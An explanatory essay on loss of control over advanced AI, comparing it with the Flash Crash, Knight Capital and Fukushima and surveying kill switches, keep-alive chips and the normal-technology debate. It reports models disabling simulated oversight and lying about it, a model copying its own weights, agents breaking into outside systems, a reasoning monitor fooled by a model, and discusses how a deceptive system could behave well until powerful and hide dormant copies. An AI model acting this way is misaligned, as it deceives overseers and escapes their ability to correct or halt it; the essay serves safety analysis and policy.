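# Why powerful AI systems that people may be unable to stop or predict are treated as a distinct safety problem

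## Two assumptions behind ordinary safety work

AI safety aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or their wider effects on society. Much of this work resembles safety work on other machines. Engineers test a system, look for ways it breaks, add safeguards, and fix what they missed once people are using it. Some researchers and policymakers think this routine may fail for the most advanced systems, because such a system may become too powerful or too widespread for anyone to stop, and because the change it brings may be so new that nobody can predict how the system will behave or how people will respond to it.

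Each reason challenges an assumption of ordinary safety work. One assumption is that an operator can stop a failing system. A factory press has a stop button, a carmaker can recall a faulty part, and a doctor can take a patient off a drug. Designers who can count on this don't have to get a system right the first time. Stopping it usually limits the harm, though it doesn't undo it, and gives people time to find the fault before they try again.

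The other assumption is that people can estimate failure rates from past experience. An engineer who knows how often a valve sticks can work out how many spare valves to fit. Safety engineers also plan for people's behaviour, such as operators getting bored or workers tying back a guard that slows them down, because they have seen it many times.

Advanced AI makes both assumptions less reliable. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to finish a task, with little step-by-step direction. It may write files, use websites or hand work to other agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which synthesises research for governments, points out that an agent's mistake can do damage directly, with no opportunity for a person to step in. The report also argues that AI failures raise distinct concerns partly because they are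 novel and hard to predict, and partly because users tend to trust confident-sounding output. The problem is most serious for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because they are nearly always recent and so have the shortest record of any models in use.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, the case for treating such systems as a distinct problem runs roughly like this:

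1. People can live with a technology that sometimes fails if they can halt it before the harm becomes irreparable, or if experience tells them beforehand how it fails and how people behave around it.
2. An AI system may become so capable or so widespread that nobody can halt it in time.
3. The same system may be so new in kind that no experience tells anyone how it will fail or how people will respond.
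4. Where 2 and 3 are both true of one system, neither of the conditions in 1 holds.
5. So people need safeguards for such a system that rely neither on halting it later nor on a record of earlier failures, and they need them before the system is in wide use.

Premise 1 requires only that people can stop a system or predict what it will do, so either concern alone is manageable. Laboratories routinely work with unpredictable systems that people can stop. A developer can run an experimental program in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and perhaps lose an afternoon's work if the program does something absurd. Nobody can remove a vaccine dose after it is given, but trials have shown how often the vaccine does harm, and a doctor can use those results to decide whether to give it.

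The expected harm from a system is *p* × *r* × *T*, where *p* is the chance that it fails, *r* is the damage it does per hour after failing, and *T* is the number of hours until someone halts it. With a reliable stop, *T* is short, and the expected harm is only *r* × *T* even if the system is certain to fail. With a good track record, *T* may be long, but people know *p* and *r* and can decline to start the system if the expected harm is too large. Without either, *T* is long and nobody can estimate *p* or *r*.

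This treats the factors as independent, but they depend on each other, which makes the combination worse than the arithmetic suggests. Stopping a system in time requires some ability to predict it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop with three functions: sensing what is going on, deciding what to do about it, and intervening. A stop button provides only the intervention. Operators who do not know what a failure looks like will press it late or never, and the paper lists lagging indicators, indecision and badly timed action among the ways the loop breaks down. Prediction also depends on the ability to stop failures, because people estimate failure rates from failures they survived and investigated. If nobody can stop the first serious failure, people may not get another trial to learn from.

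Even a working stop is not always enough. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for the makers of the most advanced models. It lists features that contribute to a "systemic" risk, including high velocity, where harm may outpace the measures against it, and changes that are difficult or impossible to reverse. In the terms used above, *r* can be so large that serious harm occurs even when *T* is short.

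The argument has two weaknesses. Premises 2 and 3 are both qualified with "may", so the conclusion is about a kind of system that could exist, and we need evidence to establish whether one does or soon will. The premises also have to be true of the same system at the same time. A developer who releases a model in stages might build up a decent record before the model spreads too far to recall, so premise 3 would weaken just as premise 2 began to apply. Waiting for a record is also risky, though. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

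In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology observes that accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices share a pattern: despite extensive testing, complicated systems outran their operators' ability to intervene. The institute concludes that loss of control is an established engineering challenge that grows more acute as systems become more capable and autonomous. This is a better reason to take the problem seriously than to call it unique to AI, because it suggests that the two assumptions were never fully secure and that AI would strain them further than earlier machines did.

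### Turing, Wiener and Good

The worry that people may be unable to intervene in what machines do is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing (1951) expected that thinking machines, once they existed, would soon outstrip human abilities, and said that people should anticipate them taking control at some stage. He was more concerned with who would end up in charge than with any particular way of intervening.

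Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came closer to the modern argument in a 1960 article in *Science*. He warned that a machine may act too fast for people to interfere before the action is complete, in which case they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. Both concerns appear here in outline, since people who cannot rely on stopping the machine have to depend on what they knew when they started it.

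In a 1965 paper, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people at every intellectual activity and so could design still better machines. Good thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Wiener had seen human slowness as the obstacle to interfering with a machine, but Good's condition raised the further problem that people might need the machine's own help to control it. Such a safeguard would work only if the machine was willing to help.

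### What counts as losing control

What these writers described is now called loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's effective control and regaining control is very hard or impossible. It is usually discussed alongside misalignment and oversight. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Oversight is how people watch, judge, correct and halt AI systems. Under any reasonable oversight, the coin agent's misalignment is a bug that someone can fix, so loss of control requires a failure of oversight as well as misalignment.

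Official definitions of loss of control differ on how severe the loss must be. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" instead. In the European Commission's chapter, loss of control covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't require that control be hard to regain, and the word "reliably" makes it much easier to meet.

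Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, compared the two definitions using the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, which had the "no clear path" wording. They considered a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database although its instructions explicitly forbade any changes. On the European wording, this arguably was a loss of control, because the user plainly could not direct the system reliably. On the Safety Report's wording it was not, because people regained control easily. The European definition can therefore apply to products already on the market, while the Safety Report's describes something that, in the judgement of Stix and colleagues, no marketed system has plausibly brought about.

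That reading fits the sentence in the European text but is probably too broad for the whole chapter. The same appendix lists the essential characteristics of a systemic risk, including a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to propagate at scale. A single wiped database would be unlikely to qualify. Stix and colleagues also found the 2025 wording unclear about cases where people could regain control, but only at enormous cost. The main text of the 2026 edition includes those cases.

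Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control, based on severity and persistence, rather than choosing between the definitions. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which requires two things: preventing the system from doing anything further, and stopping any process it has already set off. The second is easy to forget when people talk about off switches, but shutting down a computer does not halt an epidemic that the system on it helped to start. The three degrees are "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control, which they can contain only with great difficulty, and "strict" loss of control, which ends in human extinction.

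The scale is useful as vocabulary but less useful as a measurement. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They used each estimate for both severity and persistence, so every scenario scores the same on the two axes. The graph therefore cannot show a case that is severe but easily halted, or mild but impossible to halt. Those cases would be the most useful for judging whether people can stop a system.

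Chin and colleagues object that all the definitions in this family describe loss of control without first defining control. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can then lose control of things they care about, such as a food supply, through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control of anything. By this standard, loss of control has been possible for a very long time and doesn't require anything close to superintelligence. This broader idea covers cases that the image of an escaped machine leaves out. Bengio and colleagues include part of it as *passive* loss of control, in which society comes to depend on AI so heavily that human control erodes, but their own risk assessment concerns the active kind.

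### The 2026 assessment

In that assessment, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks" but show early signs of the relevant capabilities. They based this judgment on three conditions, all of which a loss of control would require: the system must be capable of undermining human control, have a propensity to use its capabilities that way, and be deployed with the access to do so.

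Most of the reassurance came from evidence that models lacked the necessary capabilities. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In one study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the model copied them to a new server. But models generally failed in basic ways when they did such things, or the researchers caught them. They could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves in the real world, such as passing a cloud provider's identity checks. Agents also lost track of long tasks, and a loss of control would require several of these abilities to work together over an extended period.

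The authors were less sure about propensity. They thought the evidence was not enough to tell whether today's behaviour would scale up into something dangerous. They also reported that experts disagree widely. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

The judgement dates from February 2026, before that summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. At the time, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably finish tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, and that the length of task agents could handle had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2026, agents were often completing software work that takes a skilled person a day or more. This removes one of the main reasons Bengio and colleagues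 had for thinking the risk was not immediate, though it does not show that agents could evade a determined effort to shut them down, which also requires other abilities.

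## How AI compares with other technologies that are hard to stop or predict

A risk can grow without being a new kind of risk. People have had to halt fast or dangerous machines before, and official investigators have examined several of the failures in detail. Useful questions about each case are how quickly anyone could halt the machine, whether halting it made things safe, and how much people already knew about that kind of failure.

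### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down about 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated the fall. Their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to sell E-Mini contracts, which are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. It wanted to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion.

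The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. At first, many of the likely buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms soon began reselling the contracts, largely to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading pushed up the volume, so the program sold faster even though real buyers were disappearing. The sale took 20 minutes, while the company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts.

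At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, without anyone having to notice the fall or decide what to do about it. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. According to the regulators' earlier *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the mechanism pauses trading when stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level, would carry the price outside a range of six points either way. The mechanism had worked several times before, including during the 2008 financial crisis, although the speed and scope of this fall were unprecedented.

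The pause halted the market but not the program, which kept selling until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the low point. The pause helped because it gave buyers time to return, though they did not all return at once. The gap between buying and selling prices soon went back to normal, but FIA, a futures industry association, reported that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

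Other pauses made the Flash Crash worse. Many trading firms had systems that stopped automatically after sudden price moves so that staff could check their data and exposure. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but so many firms withdrew together that some shares had almost no buyers, and trades went through at a penny or at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by 60% or more from those a few minutes earlier. Markets are safer to halt than most things, because a few seconds without trading does little harm and people can undo some of the damage afterwards. Even so, an official advisory committee thought a five-second pause might be too short after major news, according to *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* in the trade publication FOW.

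### Knight Capital

In 2012, the US broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop its own router, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure to a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signalled to this function when an order was complete, and did not test the function again.

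In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of a trading router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old function. On 1 August, customer orders carrying that switch reached the eighth server and activated the old code, whose check for when to stop no longer worked. The router produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

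Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, though nothing in the SEC's account suggests that the firm was technically unable to disconnect the router. Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. The firm's main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits it was supposed to help staff enforce, and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't review them.

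When the router stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own (a short position). Stopping the router kept these positions from growing, but Knight still had to get rid of them. It lost more than $460 million on them, or roughly $10 million for every minute the router ran. Knight also paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

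That rule shows that regulators had anticipated this kind of failure. Knight had some experience of it too, having lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes. The firm fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### A reactor after shutdown

Nuclear reactors have fast, well-tested shutdown systems. When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, and control rods ended the chain reaction within seconds. But the fuel kept producing heat as the radioactive products of earlier reactions decayed. Nobody can switch off this "decay heat", which starts at a few per cent of a reactor's full power and shrinks with time.

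In *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), attributes the accident to the failure to cool the reactors. A reactor is stable only in cold shutdown, when the water inside it is below 100°C. To reach that state, operators have to inject coolant, lower the pressure and remove the heat. The tsunami that followed the earthquake disabled much of the electrical equipment they needed.

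During the Fukushima Daiichi accident, the operators lost many of their instruments and had little indication of the plant's condition, according to *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary of the official findings by the British group Supporters of Nuclear Energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says radioactive releases forced more than 100,000 people to leave the area. *IAEA releases director general's report on Fukushima Daiichi accident* calls the accident the worst emergency at a nuclear power plant since Chernobyl in 1986.

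Engineers had decades of reactor records and could calculate decay heat well, so inexperience explains little of this. They were much less prepared to lose power and instruments at the same time, and the IAEA called for cooling systems that work even in conditions beyond those a plant was designed for. Even a long record of operating a machine may not cover the circumstances in which people most need to stop it.

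Fukushima is also a clear example of a shutdown that worked but still left people in danger. An AI system running a power grid could pose the same problem, because people could safely switch it off only if something else was ready to take over.

### Accidents in which every part works

In all three cases, the machine was only part of what went wrong. System-safety engineers, who study how accidents arise from the way parts interact, would expect this. Their best-known approach, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as keeping a whole system, including its people and rules, within set limits. On this view, an accident means that control failed somewhere in the system, even if no component broke.

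*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is STAMP's method for finding hazards before an accident. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, list the control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could happen.

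The paper's demonstration concerns a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Barrett and colleagues look for problems at each point of a control loop like the one Chin and colleagues describe: the sensor, the controller that makes decisions, the actuator that carries them out, and the controlled process itself. An AI system may be the controller or the controlled process, so an analysis that looked only for faults in the model would miss much of the loop. Barrett and colleagues stress that each AI could operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard.

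Knight's failure fits this scheme well. The router was the controlled process, and it contained dead code that could still run. The monitoring tool was a poor sensor. The staff were the controller, but they had no procedure to follow, and no automatic control could cut the router off when its positions grew too large. Fixing almost any of these weaknesses could have limited the loss. In the Flash Crash, arguably nothing malfunctioned. The selling program followed its instructions and the high-frequency traders behaved much as usual, but together they produced a collapse that none of the participants intended.

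This is good evidence that some loss of control over AI will be of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence about the most advanced systems. Barrett and colleagues do not try to address alignment, and they leave open whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people. Their analysis covers a simple control loop and does not yet fully address groups of AI agents, systems that improve themselves, or systems with no single controller. The claim that AI is distinct also looks strongest in those cases.

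### What AI may add

An AI system may be able to predict what its overseers will do and choose its actions accordingly, whereas Knight's router had no model of the staff trying to fix it, and decay heat does not change when someone measures it. If an AI system also had some reason to avoid shutdown, it could interfere with the monitoring as well as the means of stopping it.

A common way to make machines safer is to combine independent safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times, for unrelated reasons, both should fail together only once in 10,000 times. That calculation no longer holds if an AI system can search for a situation in which both fail. In Knight Capital's 2012 trading failure, poor monitoring and poor procedures coincided without anyone arranging it, whereas a capable AI system working against its overseers could look for such coincidences.

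Copying also makes an AI system harder to halt. Knight's router ran on eight servers, all owned by Knight, whereas a copied AI model may run on machines that its developer cannot reach. If responders have an independent probability *q* of finding and halting each copy, their chance of halting all *n* copies is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. With *q* at 99% and 100 copies, that chance is about 37%. If any remaining copy can make more, the responders may have to start again.

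A general-purpose model also has no obvious equivalent of the exchange where E-Mini futures trade, which could pause the contract for everyone and use a six-point range as a workable definition of trouble. People use such a model in medicine, law and software development, and no single number shows that it is failing in all of them. Even in 2010, a pause in futures trading did not prevent the crisis in individual shares.

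AI also changes quickly. The physics of decay heat stays the same, so old measurements remain useful. AI developers may replace or substantially change a model within months, so a good record for one version is weaker evidence about the next. Ordinary software has this problem too, as Knight's update showed, but an AI update can also change the range of things the system can do.

Each of these features has a precedent. Computer worms copy themselves, electricity spread through almost every industry, and criminals plan around the people trying to stop them. The argument that AI is distinct depends on one system combining several of these features, to a degree that would defeat the usual safeguards.

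### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument against treating AI as exceptional comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that doing so takes neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They object to treating it as something like a separate species. They don't use "normal" to mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

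"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. It argues that most benefits and risks come from adoption, which is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station to show up clearly in productivity figures, partly because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because the danger of mistakes limited how fast companies could expand testing. If AI follows this pattern, people will see many small failures before they hand it consequential work, and will build up the track record that those who consider powerful AI a distinct safety problem say is missing.

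Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing, but they would prevent capable systems from becoming arbitrarily powerful, whereas others try to align systems that are. They don't want a person to approve every action, because people tend to start approving actions without checking them. They prefer safeguards such as monitoring, giving a system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and circuit breakers that halt operations at a set threshold. A circuit breaker triggered the five-second trading pause of 2010.

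Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research may show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers, in early 2025, gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements could settle which. They also doubt that organisations would give great power to a system that takes instructions too literally. An organisation would shut down and redesign a robot that stole paperclips because it had been told to fetch them quickly, long before trusting it with more power.

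One view is that AI accidents, leaving aside military AI, are better compared with nuclear power than with nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build weapons, but not to build unsafe power stations, because the harm from an accident falls mostly on the country that allowed it. Safety fears led to a backlash that held back nuclear power in many places.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede, however, that AI risk has no precise model and no useful reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to estimate its probability. They conclude that policymakers should not restrict AI on the basis of estimates of that probability. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something unexpected happens, through measures such as early-warning systems and better defences for critical infrastructure. Their opponents reach a fairly similar conclusion, since they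 also want safeguards that don't depend on a track record. The two sides disagree about whether to limit who can have the most capable models, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue would concentrate power and could make society more fragile.

A year and a half later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more emphasis on how far AI could transform society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced in their own test. They still expect the pace of social transformation to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

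Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups. The first, which includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, assumes that superintelligence would remove every obstacle to rapid change. The second treats existing institutions as fixed and wants AI to fit around them. In medicine, for example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make the trials faster too.

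That aim is reasonable, but it is in tension with the earlier essay, where slow institutions were one reason to expect that people would have time to notice and correct failures. Reforms that help useful AI spread faster could shorten that time, which makes the argument depend more on resilience.

### Replies to the normal-technology view

Slow adoption delays AI's arrival in important positions, but it does less to limit how fast harm happens once AI is there. Financial firms automated their trading over many years, yet the Flash Crash took only minutes. An AI agent can also reach organisations that never adopted it, as the break-ins of summer 2026 showed. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an agent that escapes from a careless user and copies itself. They would rely on much the same defences as against human attackers, chiefly good cybersecurity, so their optimism depends on how well those defences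 work.

A more basic difficulty with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of gradual trust is that it assumes a system's conduct in minor tasks is a fair guide to its conduct in important ones. A deceptive system could behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. Whether this is right is probably the most important disagreement between the two sides. Early testing can provide a track record, much as a vaccine trial does, if developers can detect deception reliably. Otherwise, a clean record may show only that the system has not yet had a good opportunity to misbehave.

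Others object that the change Narayanan describes would not be normal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that the automation of the Industrial Revolution mostly replaced manual labour and simple, repetitive tasks. Narayanan expects AI to take over a much wider range of work, including most of the decisions that Tim Cook made as head of Apple. The disagreement is partly about the word "normal", since Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as normal. But the objection suggests that past technologies may be a poor guide to how people will adapt, even if adoption is slow.

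The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the opposite position from Narayanan and Kapoor. An online supplement, *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, gives ten reasons why superintelligent AI would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons, some of which already apply to existing models. Engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it, while AI developers have no comparable understanding of what they are making. A developer who has trained one model can also deploy 100,000 copies a week later, which is not possible with a bomb. Other reasons concern people's attitudes. World leaders fear nuclear war and work to avoid it, whereas AI experts disagree about whether AI poses any danger.

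The remaining reasons are the most alarming and the easiest for an opponent to reject. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, do not improve themselves and do not make their own plans. These differences matter a great deal if superintelligence is possible, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual concept of it is incoherent. They also compare AI with power stations, while the comparison here is mainly with weapons.

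The supplement acknowledges that some features of AI could make it easier to manage than a nuclear power plant. People who fully understood AI could choose much of how a system works, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. AI might also help align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from either advantage, because nobody understands AI well enough and people lack a good way to check an AI's work on alignment.

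They also claim that humanity has only one chance to get superintelligence right, whereas when a nuclear plant explodes, people elsewhere can learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many smaller failures to come first. Even if they are right, those failures help only if they resemble the later, larger ones and if organisations respond to more than the immediate fault. Knight Capital had a smaller failure in October 2011 but still lost $460 million in another one ten months later.

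## What it takes to stop an AI system

Shutting down the machine is often the easiest part of stopping an AI system. People first have to notice the problem, trace it to a particular system and decide to act. They then have to cut the system off from computing power, networks or credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems), confirm that nothing is still running, and keep the system off. The trading firm Knight Capital owned every server its faulty order-routing software ran on, but still needed about 45 minutes to stop it, largely because its staff did not understand what was going wrong.

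A kill switch is any technical means of halting an AI system quickly. For *What even is an AI kill switch?*, published in *Scientific American*, Hall asked several researchers about the idea. Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, called it more of an aspiration than a reality. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred to speak of an "ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. He thought these measures would be useless to a company that had not decided beforehand how to respond when something went wrong.

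### How each step can fail

Harmful actions are hard to notice when they look like ordinary work. An agent that writes code and logs in to websites all day gives few obvious signs when it does either without permission. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. But models may behave differently in tests than in use, and anyone can modify an openly released model and run it where nobody is watching.

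Developers use AI models to monitor other AI models, since people cannot read everything that agents write. But a monitor can make the same mistake as the model it watches. After one of its models attacked real systems during a 2026 test, Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the attack. Most would have, but one that reads a model's written reasoning missed it because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

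Tracing an AI system's activity to its source matters because the people who notice the activity may not be the people who can stop it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found AI agents inside its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company could not tell which model was driving the agents, or whether that model ran on some company's service or was an open one running on the attacker's own machines. Staff could remove the agents from Hugging Face's computers but could not switch off the model.

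Hugging Face also had difficulty analyzing the evidence, a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models it first tried refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then used an open model on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien recommend lasting, verifiable identifiers for AI agents that interact with critical infrastructure. Identifiers would make tracing much quicker where operators cooperate, though an agent working outside its instructions might not present one.

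Once people know which system is responsible, they still have to decide whether to stop it. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Nitzberg points out that people may have to decide before they have all the information. Staff on call can only guess how likely a real failure is and how much damage it would do each hour, but they usually know quite well what work they will lose by stopping the system.

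Cutting off an AI system's power or processors stops it from computing. Cutting off its network connection keeps it from reaching anything new, but it may go on computing. If it loses only its credentials, it can still run and communicate, and it may find other credentials. None of these measures stops code that the system has already placed on someone else's machine.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need to function worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. In principle, people could end its global operation by denying it any one of them. But he thinks some of the five could be enough on their own for a system to survive in one area, so it might keep running there after a worldwide shutdown.

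Because of those remnants, people have to confirm that nothing is still running. A lack of activity proves little, because a stored model does nothing until someone or something starts it. Gruetzemacher warns that a system working against its overseers might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. To rule this out, responders would need a complete list of the places a copy could be, and they would have to compile it from records the system may have been able to alter.

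The last step is to keep the system off. Gruetzemacher separates *containment*, which halts an incident, from *neutralisation*, which removes its cause. If people lift containment before they remove the cause, they restore the conditions that led to the incident. Neutralisation may be simple after an accident, for example if the cause was a channel through which several systems were reinforcing each other's errors. It would be much harder against a system that was trying to get itself running again.

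### One set of servers or many

How hard it is to stop an AI system depends heavily on where the system is. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." A company that controls the servers can cut their power or their network connection. Vermeer thought a global cut-off would be almost impossible, but that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

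Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, made a similar distinction in an interview with the news agency AFP, published by RTL Today as *Debate over potential dangers* (2026). He said that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power, but that stopping it becomes more complicated if it has been able to act beyond the environment it started in. His example was an AI system that spreads a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. People would then have to stop the copies on every affected device at the same time.

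The computer scientist Hussein Abbass, whom AFP also cited, sorts AI systems into three levels of complexity. The simplest is a centralised system entirely under its operator's control, which he thinks could be shut down in an emergency, both in theory and in practice. The other two are decentralised, with AI programs that have permission to act on other software, machines or whole systems. Stopping everything in these decentralised systems would be much more difficult.

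How to stop a decentralised AI system depends on whether the model itself has spread or only its agents' activity. A model may run in one data centre while its agents act through accounts and computers in many organisations. Switching off that data centre stops all new decisions at once, but people still have to clean up whatever the agents left elsewhere. If the model itself has spread to computers that other people own, shutting down one site is not enough. The largest models need a lot of specialised hardware, so they can run undetected in fewer places than an ordinary worm, but this is less true of smaller models.

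Copies make an AI system hard to stop even when responders are very good at finding them. If responders have an independent 99% chance of finding each copy, they have only a 37% chance of finding all of 100. With 1,000 copies, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, and they miss ten copies on average. To have a 99% chance of finding all 1,000, they would need to reduce their chance of missing each copy to about 1 in 100,000.

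These figures are bleak partly because they are for only one search. If a second search also finds 99% of whatever is left, the chance of having found all 1,000 copies rises to about 90%, and a third search brings it to 99.9%. Repeated searches help if the responders missed the remaining copies by chance. They fail if those copies are somewhere the search cannot reach, or if the copies multiply quickly enough. Each search leaves 1% of the copies, so their number grows if every survivor turns into more than 100 copies before the next search. This is why Papernot wants to stop all the copies of a worm at once.

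### Chips that need permission to run

Nitzberg suggests avoiding the search by designing every data-centre chip to require a "keep-alive" signal. An authorised body would send each chip a message every minute, and a chip that did not receive one would stop working.

A system can defeat an ordinary off switch by blocking the command, but a chip that needs a regular keep-alive signal to run would stop if the signal were blocked. For this to be secure, each message would need a digital signature that only the authorised body could produce. It would also have to differ from every earlier message, or someone could record one and keep replaying it. If both conditions held, a chip would stop within a minute or so of the authorised body withholding the signal, wherever the chip was.

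Gruetzemacher includes cryptographic authorisation built into hardware among the measures that could keep recovery from a loss of control possible, though extremely costly. Security would then rest on mathematical limits that even a very intelligent system cannot get around, so the system would have to use less certain methods, such as persuading the people who hold the keys.

The scheme has drawbacks. Chips already in use would keep running without the signal unless their owners could add the mechanism. A fault at the authorised body could stop work at hospitals and banks within a minute. Designers might therefore prefer to send the signal every hour or every day, but that would give a dangerous system longer to act. Governments would also have to agree on who sends it.

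By withholding the keep-alive signal from all chips, the authorities could stop a system without knowing where it was running, but almost all of the work they interrupted would be harmless. To stop only the dangerous system, they would have to know which chips it was using, which brings back the problem of tracing. Either approach works only after somebody notices a reason to withhold the signal.

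### Stopping a system everywhere

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do if those precautions had failed. He assumes an AI system outside human control has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens imminent catastrophe. He looks only at technical measures that could have a global effect and that the country could take quickly and alone. This excludes cutting power to particular data centres, which he expects would usually be a better option if people knew where the system was.

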